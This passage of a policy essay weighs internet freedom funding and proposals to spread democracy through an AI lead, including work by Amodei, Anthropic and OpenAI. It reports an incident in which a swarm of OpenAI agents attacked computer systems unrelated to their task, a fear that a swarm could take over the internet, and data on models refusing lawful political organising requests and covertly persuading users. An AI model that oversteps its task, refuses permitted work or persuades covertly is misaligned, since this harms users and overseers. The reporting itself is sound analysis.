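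At the start of December, the proposal was not law. The House had passed its own defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, the Senate's bill had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The Senate had not adopted Blackburn's text by 1 December, but negotiators could still add it to the final bill, according to an opponent who writes as DataRepublican (2026, *Lame-Duck Lawmakers Plot $50 Million Annual Taxpayer Giveaway To An Untouchable Nonprofit*).

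Supporters of a board that the agency can't remove can point to 2020 and 2025, when a political appointee tried to take over the Fund or cut off its money. Such a board would make a takeover harder. DataRepublican objects to this arrangement because taxpayers would lose their main check on the Fund's leaders if the agency could no longer approve or dismiss them. The Fund already withholds the details of its foreign grants from its public tax filings. Three suppliers, Psiphon, nthLink and Lantern, received most of the $44 million in contract spending reported in its latest filing.

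Parts of this criticism hold up. Under the amendment, government auditors may examine the Fund's accounts but don't have to. That is a good reason to worry because, as DataRepublican points out, the State Department failed to carry out even the legally required audits of the National Endowment for Democracy, a similar non-profit. The last one covered fiscal 2015–16. The Fund would also fall outside the Freedom of Information Act. There is a case for hiding the names of foreign grantees, because a published list would help the police in their countries, but that doesn't justify secrecy about American suppliers.

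"Untouchable" is an exaggeration, however. The amendment doesn't set any amount, including the $50 million a year in the headline, and Congress would still decide how much to give. An agency could also end a grant if the Fund seriously broke its terms. Supporters are limited in what they can promise too, because an independent board can refuse an appointee's orders but can't pay for servers if Congress or the White House stops the money.

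The Fund would not be independent of American foreign policy either. Under the text in the Congressional Record, it would favour countries "important to the national interest of the United States" and help maintain the American government's technological advantage over authoritarian ones. Such language helps to win votes, and in their January letter the senators likewise called the Iranian people the most powerful source of pressure on the Islamic Republic. In July, Psiphon and Lantern signed a letter supporting two other Iran amendments, one of which would have a Pentagon unit develop technology to overcome shutdowns. FDD Action's *Bipartisan Coalition of National Security Experts, Human Rights Advocates, and Technology Leaders* (2026) quotes that letter as saying that helping Iranians communicate would advance American security interests.

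An Iranian prosecutor could use any of this as evidence in court. But hiding the motive, as ZunZuneo's designers did, would be worse once the truth came out. It would be safer to narrow the aim itself to serving anyone whose government blocks the internet, including people in countries friendly to Washington, though that would probably make funding harder to get.

### When the sponsor changes

The agenda assumed that the United States would remain a secure democracy while it promoted freedom elsewhere. *Freedom in the World*, Freedom House's annual index of political rights and civil liberties, gave the country 94 points out of 100 for 2010 and 83 for 2020. The 2026 edition recorded a further decline, though Freedom House still rates the United States free. Freedom House has long relied on American government money, so it is unlikely to be biased against the United States.

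The danger of a lower democracy score lies in who controls the sponsor, not in how well a VPN works. If a president can cut off a programme that Congress has funded, its users depend on the courts and Congress to restrain that president, and both weaken as checks when a democracy declines. A sponsor that becomes less tolerant of critics may also start to choose grantees for their loyalty. Foreign governments can rebut American criticism more easily, fairly or not. Any programme with a single sponsor faces similar risks, since the sponsoring country could elect a government that dislikes the programme.

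### What made sponsorship easier to trust

Users did not need to trust Washington's intentions if they, or experts they believed, could check what its money had produced. Three American-backed projects differed greatly in this respect:

| | Tor | ZunZuneo | Starlink terminals sent to Iran in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the American role public? | Yes | No | Not when they were sent |
| Could outsiders inspect the code? | Yes | No | No |
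| Who could end the service? | No single funder, since volunteers run the relays | The US government | SpaceX |

Open code did the most to build trust in the tool itself, because experts who distrust the American government can check the program for back doors. They cannot see from the code what happens on the servers, where an operator may keep records, so audits have to cover the servers too. Publishing the sponsor's name lets people weigh the risk of being caught with the tool, though some will then decide not to use it.

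Independent boards protect against a sponsor's appointee who wants to redirect the money to friends or a favoured product. The Fund's board mattered in 2020 for this reason, but it could do much less in 2025, when the threat was to the funding itself.

Having several funders would make a tool less likely to lose all its funding at once. If each funder has a 10 percent chance of withdrawing in a given year, a tool with one funder has a 10 percent chance of losing all its funding that year. With three equal funders who decide independently, that chance falls to 0.1 percent, although the chance of losing at least one funder rises to about 27 percent. The average loss is the same, but a developer who loses a third of the budget can usually keep the servers running. Tor has raised money from the Swedish government and private donors as well as from the US government.

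However, real funders don't decide independently. The Netherlands, which Kaye gives as one alternative to American money, was also cutting its foreign aid in 2025. Donations and foundation grants follow different cycles from government budgets, so a mix of public and private money is safer than money from three governments that may all cut at once.

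## Proposals to use a lead in AI to spread political freedom

Proposals to spread political freedom with AI rely on an AI lead, which is the time by which one country's best AI systems are ahead of a rival's. Proponents, some of whom run companies that sell AI, expect AI to bring so much military power and economic growth that the leading countries could influence other governments directly. Governments badly want both, whereas a sponsor of circumvention tools can offer people little more than a way past a filter.

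### Amodei's coalition

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out the entente strategy in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay mostly about the good that AI could do. His plan rejects the 1990s hope among American policymakers that free trade would liberalise China. *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr, 2025) quotes him as writing that this "very much didn't happen". Amodei also thought the internet had probably helped authoritarian governments by improving their tools for propaganda and surveillance, and he saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself.

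Democracies would therefore have to secure the advantage deliberately. A coalition of democracies would control the supply chain for AI, expand quickly, and keep adversaries from getting advanced chips and the machines that make them. It would use military superiority to put pressure on other countries, while offering more and more of them a share in AI's benefits in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. The last holdouts would eventually be so isolated that they would do better to stop competing with democracies and accept the same offer.

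Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to promote peaceful uses of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) had made the same comparison three months earlier, but for a proposal aimed at global security and prosperity.

The deal would require adversaries to change their foreign policy but not to hold elections. Corr, who publishes the *Journal of Political Risk*, describes how it could lead to democracy in China. Beijing would first stop its aggression against Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea in return for AI-enhanced goods and services. AI would then defeat Chinese censorship, and better-informed citizens would build a movement strong enough to win democratic reforms. Corr admits this may sound unlikely. His plan would work only if democracies had a monopoly on the most powerful AI and AI became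 vastly more capable than it was when he wrote.

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, is mainly about dangers, including those from democracies. Dictators today need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Amodei fears that automated weapons and AI surveillance would remove this limit on their power. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest threat, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, other non-democratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies like his own.

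His rule is that democracies should use AI for defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright. He would allow autonomous weapons, which have legitimate uses, but with safeguards, mainly to prevent a handful of people from commanding a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Once democracies had accepted these limits, they would press for an international taboo on the worst abuses. He also wants their intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", which goes well beyond the internet freedom agenda's funding of VPNs.

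In another essay in June 2026, Amodei set out terms for joining the coalition. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment, deny them to adversaries, and defend each other against hostile AI. They would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those he proposed for the United States, including a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home. But each would keep "full authority over its own affairs", and the coalition would welcome less like-minded countries that met its standards. A government that had never held a free election could apparently join if it gave up AI-powered repression. Admitting such governments would help the coalition grow but make membership less effective at spreading democracy.

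Anthropic would benefit from much of what Amodei proposes. It competes with Chinese AI companies, which need the chips he wants to deny them, and it supplies American defence and intelligence agencies. Its share sale in November 2026 raised $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic's interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and some of the proposals would restrict Anthropic too.

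### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two possible worlds in 2028. In the good one, the United States has stopped most chip smuggling, closed the loophole that lets Chinese companies rent advanced chips in foreign data centres, and curbed distillation attacks, in which Chinese labs use thousands of fake accounts to collect American models' answers and train their own models on them. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead, up from an estimated "at least several months" when the paper appeared. In the bad world, Chinese models are nearly as good as American ones, and cheap Chinese data centres serve much of the Global South.

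Anthropic mainly argues that a lead would let democracies set the rules and norms for AI and give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. It also expects the best systems to make it harder for authoritarian states to violate people's rights. But it doesn't predict that any autocracy will become a democracy. Even in its good scenario, Chinese AI companies still have customers in "a narrow group of autocracies", so the people with the least freedom might see little of the benefit.

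The paper's first two recommendations are tighter chip controls and action against distillation. Its third is for the government to champion exports of American AI. An AI company has an obvious interest in all three.

### Offers to other countries

OpenAI made a more direct offer in May 2025 with a programme called OpenAI for Countries. It proposed to help governments build data centres at home and adapt ChatGPT to local needs, while partner countries would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's American data-centre project. OpenAI called this "democratic AI", meaning in part that people can choose how they use AI and governments don't use it to amass control. The first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies that bans political parties and had earlier blocked Signal. OpenAI could argue that the partnership limits China's influence because the Emirates would otherwise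 have bought Chinese systems, but this doesn't show that it would make the Emirates more democratic.

Two months later President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of the American AI stack, meaning the chips, data centres, models and applications used to deliver AI services. Groups of companies can propose complete packages for foreign buyers, and the government can help with financing. The order aims to extend American leadership, reduce dependence on adversaries' technology and spread American standards. Democratisation isn't among its goals, but others, including Anthropic, hope that American systems will spread democratic norms. Chhabra (2025) argued similarly to a Senate committee on Anthropic's behalf, saying that either democratic or authoritarian values would set the standard for AI.

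Amodei is less enthusiastic about treating AI as an export industry. In January he said that selling chips to China to spread the American "tech stack" was like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the missile casings. In June he objected more generally to treating AI as an instrument of trade policy, because he expects AI to matter at least as much as nuclear weapons. His company's support for exports is consistent with this only if adversaries don't get advanced chips through the buyers.

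### Four routes from a lead to freedom

The proposals combine four ways of turning a lead into political freedom, each with a causal chain of its own.

| Route | Steps that must all hold | What success would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Denying repressive governments AI | Democracies control something these governments need and can't make. The governments can't smuggle, rent or copy enough of it. Their repression depends on what they lack. | Rulers keep their present tools but don't gain stronger ones |
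| Trading access for political commitments | The benefits are large, and the coalition can withhold them. No rival offers a good substitute. The ruler values them above the cost of the commitment. The coalition checks compliance and punishes cheating, even by useful allies. | Governments do what they promised, which may fall short of free elections |
| Setting norms through exported systems | Countries buy the systems. The systems have built-in limits that protect rights. Buyers can't remove the limits or use something else for police work. | Repressive uses become harder or less acceptable |
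| Giving citizens AI directly | People can reach the AI without the state reading their questions. They use it for politics and act together. Their movement survives the state's response. | Citizens gain the means to change their government |

The simplest proposal is to deny advanced AI to repressive governments, but this can only withhold what they don't yet have. Anthropic's main example of AI repression is Xinjiang, where the Chinese authorities combined facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. They built that system without today's most advanced models, so a lead in those models would not remove it.

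The coalition's offer is worth only as much as its advantage over the next best one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coalition's AI would raise a country's income by 10 percent and cheaper Chinese AI would raise it by 7 percent. The coalition is then offering only an extra 3 percent, and a ruler who expects to go to prison after free elections will not hold them for that. The ruler might well accept a smaller commitment, such as not buying Chinese chips, and the coalition would be tempted to settle for it and call the ruler a partner.

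Exported AI systems can spread democratic norms only if the seller keeps some control over them. A government that runs an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, can remove its safeguards. Amodei also notes that governments could seize the data centres that foreign companies build on their territory. If the seller does keep control, buyers may worry about depending on a foreign company and its government, as many did after the Snowden leaks.

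Trying to spread political freedom by giving citizens AI relies on the same causal chain as the internet freedom agenda, with AI in place of the internet. Corr's plan for China takes this approach, so it depends on the theory that people will demand reform once they learn what the state has hidden, which Zuckerman thought had a poor record. Helping citizens can also conflict with efforts to deny their country AI. Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their services in China, so a Chinese dissident who wants to use Claude or ChatGPT has to get past the company's restrictions as well as the firewall. Google created the same problem for Iranians when it refused to carry disguised traffic from Iran because of American sanctions.

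### Preventing autocracy and ending it

Preventing the spread of autocracy means stopping dictatorships from conquering or intimidating democracies, and stopping governments of any kind from gaining new tools of repression. Democratising an existing autocracy means changing who holds power there. Success at preventing autocracy from spreading is not evidence that existing autocracies can be democratised. If export controls kept China's armed forces a generation behind and so deterred an attack on Taiwan, they would protect a democracy of 23 million people, but the Communist Party could remain as secure at home as before.

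The internet freedom agenda aimed to help people change their own governments, so its disappointing results there provide little evidence about whether an AI lead could deter an invasion. They count against Corr's version of the plan much more than against Anthropic's.

Amodei's argument about human enforcers connects the two goals. Egypt's army stayed largely neutral in 2011 and the president fell, but a government with an automated army would not have needed the soldiers' consent. Keeping such weapons from dictators would preserve the chance that a later movement succeeds. That is a good reason to deny them the weapons, even if doing so frees nobody in the near term. The argument doesn't show how large that chance is, however, and Iran's rulers have found enough people willing to shoot in every major wave of protest since 2009.

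In January, Amodei suggested a possible stronger version of his view, in which AI could make democracy the only viable form of government, much as the industrial revolution made feudalism unworkable. However, his own account of surveillance and drone armies suggests that powerful AI could make autocracy more stable. People would then be less able to reject autocracy, even though they would have more reason to.

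### Racing

The physicist Max Tegmark responded to the entente strategy within days in *The AGI Entente Delusion*. Tegmark heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. He argues that the strategy is fundamentally flawed and against American security interests, whatever one's ethical views. His main reason is that nobody knows how to control AI much more capable than people, so the country that wins the race could lose control of what it has built, whether or not it is a democracy. Elsewhere, Tegmark describes a camp within AI safety that thinks superintelligence is inevitable and concludes that its own side had better build it first.

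Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an alternative in which the United States and China lead a coalition to halt dangerous advances in AI while people keep using current, safe systems. Because neither country trusts the other, the plan relies heavily on ways to verify that nobody is secretly training a more powerful system.

Anthropic replies that a large lead makes racing less dangerous. When two sides are nearly level, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A country two years ahead has time to stop and fix a problem. This is a reasonable argument for having a lead but a weaker one for trying to get it, because the trailing side may respond by speeding up. Bauschard (2026) agrees in *The Race to What?* that the United States can't simply stop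 while China continues, but asks how China would react if America came close to the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants, and how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too.

Events in 2026 made Tegmark's worry more concrete. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. He still believes that companies can build AI safely, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

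### Power in the leading states

If AI gives its owner as much power as Amodei expects, the plan concentrates that power in the United States and a few allies. The magazine Current Affairs objects that the plan would strengthen the world's most lethal military under a president it calls an imperialist, and that dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies is simplistic. Bauschard adds that an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of strength might not stay under American control.

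Amodei accepts part of this criticism. He writes that AI tools need so few people to operate them that a democratic government could get around the safeguards that stop it from turning its army on its own citizens. He adds that these safeguards are already eroding in some democracies. In June he suggested giving judges or a legal review panel an "off switch" for autonomous weapons, and giving people in disputes with the government access to AI at least as capable as the government's. He doesn't fully trust companies either, so he wants companies and governments to check each other.

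These limits are more serious than any the internet freedom agenda imposed on its sponsor. They have to be in force before the lead becomes overwhelming, because a government that already commands an automated army would be hard to restrain. A change of president in Washington endangered funding for circumvention tools, but with an AI lead, a bad change of government could endanger the freedom of the coalition's own citizens.

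The limits also protect people abroad less clearly than people at home. Amodei's firmest rule on surveillance covers domestic use, but Snowden's documents damaged trust in American technology largely by showing how the NSA spied on foreigners. A proposed taboo on the worst uses of AI surveillance might eventually protect foreigners too, though it would still allow a lot of ordinary spying.

### Containment

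Chinese leaders already describe American policy as containment. In March 2023, Xi Jinping accused Western countries, led by the United States, of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression". That October, his government's Global AI Governance Initiative opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and Amodei's coalition would be such a group. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the coalition's plan to share supply chains with friends and close them to adversaries as Cold War logic.

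Amodei and Anthropic don't deny that they want to hold the Chinese state back. They answer that they oppose the Communist Party, not the Chinese people, who would suffer most from AI repression, and that ideally every country would join the coalition. Anthropic also points out that Beijing began investing heavily in its own chip industry years before the export controls, so the controls can't have caused that effort. Similarly, there is evidence that China built its censorship system before Clinton's speeches. In both cases, American policy may still have made Beijing try harder.

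The plan's stated aims make Beijing hard to reassure. An offer to share benefits is more credible when the other side can accept it without risking its hold on power. Amodei has suggested that autocracy may be unacceptable in an age of powerful AI and has proposed using AI to weaken autocracies from within. Chinese officials therefore have reason to suspect that accepting his first deal would lead to further demands. Corr, who supports the strategy, describes that sequence. A promise to leave China's political system alone would be more reassuring, but it would mean giving up the goal of democratising China.

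### Slowing down while staying ahead

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines legislation to limit the pace of AI development in the United States, but still rejects a pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants Washington to coordinate with Beijing on safety while keeping the export controls. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a model that advances the frontier for research on improving later models.

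Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l’IA*, calls the essay an update of Amodei's doctrine. The goal is still to lead. In 2024 the plan was for the coalition to use its lead for deterrence and bargaining. Under the new plan, developers would also use some of it to wait until their models are safe. A six-week delay is nearly a quarter of a six-month lead, but only about 6 to 12 percent of the 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's good scenario. One company's delay need not shorten the country's lead by the full six weeks, since its American competitors may carry on. Slowing down therefore makes export controls more important to Amodei's plan, because they would slow China at the same time.

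In September Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) disagrees, and Lotz reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down has competitive disadvantages. Others doubt that the companies should set the pace. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing its share sale when its chief executive proposed rules for everyone. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* likewise argues that democratic processes, rather than any single lab, should determine the pace.

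The hardest part of the plan is getting China to slow down too. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to use threats to encourage a mutual slowdown. If Salib is right about China, a joint slowdown may require the United States to accept a smaller or temporary lead. That would weaken denial and bargaining, which depend on China being well behind. It would matter less for giving citizens AI directly, since a model several months behind the best can still answer a dissident's questions.

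## Whether access to AI would help people under authoritarian rule

The plan to give citizens direct access to AI works only if every step in its causal chain holds. First, someone in Tehran or Chengdu must be able to reach a capable model and get a truthful answer from it.

### Reaching a model

Governments and AI companies both restrict access to AI. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, according to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026). OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT there either.

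In October 2026, Iranians who opened the ChatGPT app began to see a message saying that it did not support their country. Gooya News (2026), citing the Iranian agency Fars, reported that American AI companies had excluded Iranians from the start, but that Iran's communications ministry had been bypassing the restriction for them at the network level. The government had apparently been giving Iranians access to an American chatbot even though it blocks Instagram. Fars is close to the Revolutionary Guards and has reason to blame sanctions, but the message appeared in OpenAI's own app.

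ChatGPT was also on the allowlist that Iran introduced in late January 2026, while Instagram, Telegram, YouTube and X stayed blocked. The authorities may fear ChatGPT less than services that connect citizens to each other, because people can't use it to call others to a march. The blocks on social media outlasted the spring shutdown. *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (Habibinia, 2026) reports that in June users still found Instagram and TikTok extremely difficult to reach, even with a VPN.

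But the list is weak evidence of what officials think of chatbots. Aceto and colleagues report that it also included PlayStation and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, including the code of circumvention tools. Officials would probably have left GitHub out if they had checked every service for political danger. They more likely chose the services that businesses, students and programmers would miss most. A month later, they cut nearly everyone off again.

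People who can reach a hosted model, which runs on a company's servers, may still not be safe using it. Encryption prevents people monitoring the network from reading a user's questions, but they can still tell that someone is using the service. The company can read the questions and usually knows whose account they came from. Vesteinsson reports that Iran's "Internet Pro" packages cost five times as much as ordinary service and required subscribers to consent to surveillance. China has required real names for internet services since at least 2012, so a Chinese chatbot company can probably tell the police who asked what.

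An open-weight model avoids these problems by running on the user's own computer, if the computer has enough memory. A model with seven billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 3.5 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters and would need about 500 gigabytes at four bits each, far more than an ordinary computer has. The small model makes more mistakes and has no information about events after its training. But people could still use it to translate and explain things during an 88-day shutdown, and friends could share it on a memory stick.

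| | American hosted model | Approved domestic model | Open-weight model on a laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can cut the user off? | The company, Washington or the user's government | The company or the user's government | Nobody, once the user has a copy |
| Who can read the questions? | The company | The company, and probably the government | Anyone who seizes the laptop |
| Does it work in a shutdown? | Only if it is on the allowlist | Often | Yes |

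### What the models answer

Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and companies must pass a security assessment before they release a chatbot that could influence public opinion. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10 percent (ChatGLM) and 60 percent (BaiChuan) of the time, with DeepSeek at 36 percent. None of the five American models refused more than 3 percent of the time. The gap was much smaller on less sensitive political topics, so weaker technology can't explain all of it. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was the only one from before the rules took effect in August 2023, though Pan and Xu warn that their study can't prove the rules caused the refusals.

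Some of the answers were worse than refusals. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Roberts found that people get around censorship when they notice it, and users can tell from a refusal, but not from a confident false answer, that someone is hiding something.

Official framing is also harder to notice than a refusal. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that human reviewers found official framing in 94 percent of the Chinese-language answers that Alibaba's Qwen gave to 32 sensitive questions, and in 78 percent of DeepSeek's. Another Chinese model, GLM-Z1, answered accurately about Tiananmen in English but refused to answer in Chinese. *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025) points out that developers can also pass on censorship unintentionally by training models on censored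 text.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political action. They set each one in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place, changing only the city names and the word for the government. The Chinese models treated the invented places much like the foreign democracy, so the mention of China was what changed their responses.

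| Share of requests refused, in English | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Four Chinese models | 86% | 24% |
| Four American models | 23% | 0% |
| Two small open-weight models | 37% | 22% |

The Chinese models refused 60 percent of requests for help with organising, compared with 33 percent of requests to express an opinion. They refused more than half of the requests to organise *in support of* the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors cared more about whether a post could gather a crowd than whether it criticised officials. In Chinese, the models more often avoided the request without openly refusing, for example by directing the user to official channels.

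The American models' refusals are a problem for anyone who hopes to help Chinese citizens by giving them American AI. These models refused 15 percent of all requests for help with organising, and almost all of those refusals concerned China. Only a third of the requests were set there, so the models must have refused about 45 percent of requests to help people organise lawfully in China. Liu and colleagues did not test why. Developers may have made the models cautious about endangering users, which is reasonable, but organisers in China still get no help when the models refuse.

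American models aren't politically neutral in other respects either. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, asked 19 models to describe nearly 4,000 political figures. How favorably the models described these figures varied by the models' region of origin and by language, and it also varied among American models. A reader in an authoritarian country would do better with several models than with one approved by the US government.

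Open weights offer a partial way around censorship because users can change the model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. But someone with the right skills and hardware has to repeat this for each new model, and most people will use whatever app is already on their phone.

### What people ask

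People in authoritarian countries do discuss politics with chatbots, but mostly to get information or explanations. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) classified 4.3 million conversations from three public collections. In the one that recorded users' locations, 4.0 percent of conversations from authoritarian countries touched on politics, compared with 3.1 percent from free ones. Across all three collections, about 65 percent of political messages asked for information or an explanation, 13 percent for help with writing, and 12 percent for help with a document, such as translating or summarising it. Only about 1 percent concerned mobilisation, party organising or dealing with public agencies.

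At those rates, 1,000 conversations from authoritarian countries would include about 40 on politics, and probably less than one about organising anything. Even 40 may be too high for the public as a whole, because Zu counts questions about taxes and benefits as political, and people who reach a foreign chatbot from a closed country may be unusually curious or well educated.

Still, a chatbot removes some of the effort that left students in Beijing uninterested in a free VPN. They had to find and read a foreign newspaper, whereas a chatbot can explain a censored event during a conversation about homework. Freedom House's *Advances In AI are Compounding Internet Freedom's Decline* (2023) suggested that ChatGPT might give people in closed countries indirect access to uncensored sources. The evidence so far supports that modest hope better than the hope that chatbots will help people organise.

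### Persuasion

A government with an AI lead might want its chatbots to argue for democracy as well as answer questions. In text conversations, AI is now more persuasive than any group of people researchers have tested against it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people argued with thousands of participants about British policy issues. AI shifted opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted them by 8 points, even though they had chosen the issues and prepared for days. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

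AI was more persuasive than the debaters because it made more claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and message length, the two were equally persuasive. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

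These participants had agreed to discuss politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose assistant for eight weeks. Some of the assistants quietly argued against their users' views on a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The covert arguments moved support for a specific proposal by 1 percentage point, with a margin of error that includes zero. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21 points.

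The covert version failed partly because users seldom gave it a chance to bring up the policy. Four in ten of the targeted users never saw the policy mentioned, even after the researchers added features that steered people towards economic topics. Users who got more of the covert messages were no more persuaded. Users also rated this version as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues point out that their instructions were deliberately restrained and that a company could train a model to persuade more effectively. An authoritarian government might also have more success at home, because annoyed users can't switch to competing chatbots if the government has blocked them.

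If the two effects carried over to another country, open persuasion would change more minds than covert persuasion as long as at least one user in 21 agreed to a political conversation. But neither experiment is strong evidence about changing a political system. Both measured opinions on policy in democracies, where people who change their minds can vote accordingly without fear. Under authoritarian rule, repression usually stops a change in opinion from leading to political change. Iranians who are persuaded to favour free elections have no free election to vote in, and others may already favour them. Iran's government kept slowing the internet even after its own poll had found little support for restrictions. The treated students in Beijing trusted their government less but were no more likely to report protesting.

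Covert persuasion by a foreign state is also wrong whether or not it works. The case for democracy rests on people's right to govern themselves by their own judgement, and hidden persuaders undermine that judgement by denying people the chance to ask who is speaking and why. Covert persuasion also puts people in danger without their consent, as ZunZuneo did to its Cuban subscribers. A foreign government can provide true information openly, as its broadcasters have done for decades. This weakens the defence that covert persuasion is acceptable because the rulers already manipulate these people and true information does them no harm. Once people learn of one covert programme, they also have reason to distrust every honest chatbot from the same country.

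### Helping people act together

Activists and journalists have used AI mainly for work they lacked the people to do or could not do safely. The Syrian Archive, which preserves videos of the civil war, worked with the software project VFRAME to train a program that finds a particular cluster munition in its footage, because watching all the videos would take people years. After Venezuela's disputed presidential election in July 2024, when the government was arresting journalists, a group of news outlets had AI-generated presenters read their reports so that no reporter had to appear on screen. According to Freedom House, Venezuelan state media had already shared videos by 2023 in which AI-generated people from an invented news channel praised the economy.

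The exiled Belarusian opposition ran a chatbot as a candidate in the parliamentary election of February 2024. Yas Gaspadar, which used ChatGPT, answered voters' questions, and the opposition leader Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya pointed out that the police could not arrest it. The chatbot was not on the ballot, and candidates loyal to President Lukashenko won every seat. It was a good way to mock an election without opposition candidates, and it let people ask about the opposition's programme, but it could not recruit election observers or shelter strikers.

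These uses strengthen small groups, especially those that can't afford the translators, researchers or lawyers they need, but they don't replace a large network. VK helped Russians protest in 2011 because people in the same city could find each other there, whereas a chatbot talks to each person separately. AI agents that send messages and manage lists could do more of the organising, but they would have to reach people through phones and platforms that the government already controls.

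The spread of fakes also helps officials discredit evidence of real abuses. In May 2026, according to Vesteinsson, authorities in the Mexican state of San Luis Potosí used a new law against AI disinformation to arrest two online journalists. The journalists had apparently reported on a video in which a gang accused the governor of corruption, and the governor said AI had generated the video.

### What governments do with AI

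The best evidence on AI and protest concerns facial recognition in China. In "AI-tocracy" (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared more than 9,000 reported episodes of unrest with government purchasing records. They found that local authorities bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest in their area. Winning these contracts led the companies to develop more software, including for commercial customers.

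It is harder to test whether the technology reduced protest, because police buy it where they expect trouble. The economists used the weather, which affects whether people protest but not what the police have already bought. Weather that usually brings people out led to less unrest in places that had already bought more facial-recognition AI. Those places may also have strengthened their policing in other ways, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not measure the technology's effect directly. The study also does not show whether people became happier with the government. Even so, it is better evidence that AI helps a state suppress protest than any yet produced that AI helps citizens to protest.

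Language models let governments do something similar with text. Chinese internet users have long used puns and code words to evade filters that look for banned words, but a language model can judge what a post means. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples for a system that would use a language model to flag sensitive posts, including complaints about rural poverty and corrupt police. Nobody has established who built the system or whether anyone used it. A month earlier, OpenAI had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to work on a tool for monitoring protests in Western countries. The tool apparently ran on one of Meta's open-weight Llama models. A developer can't cut off people who have downloaded an open-weight model, whether they are dissidents or the people monitoring them.

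Governments also make companies use AI for censorship. In 2023 Freedom House found that at least 22 of 70 countries required platforms to automatically remove illegal content, which often included political speech. Pan and Xu cite a Chinese campaign between April and July 2025 in which regulators had companies improve the models that block politically sensitive material.

The state benefits mainly by needing fewer people to read messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten million people each send ten messages a day and an officer can read 500 a day. Reading everything would take 200,000 officers. If a model can do it for a hundredth of a cent per message, it costs $10,000 a day. The police would still have a lot of work, because a model that wrongly flagged one message in 1,000 would produce nearly 100,000 false alarms a day. A government that mainly wants people to feel watched may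 not mind the false alarms.

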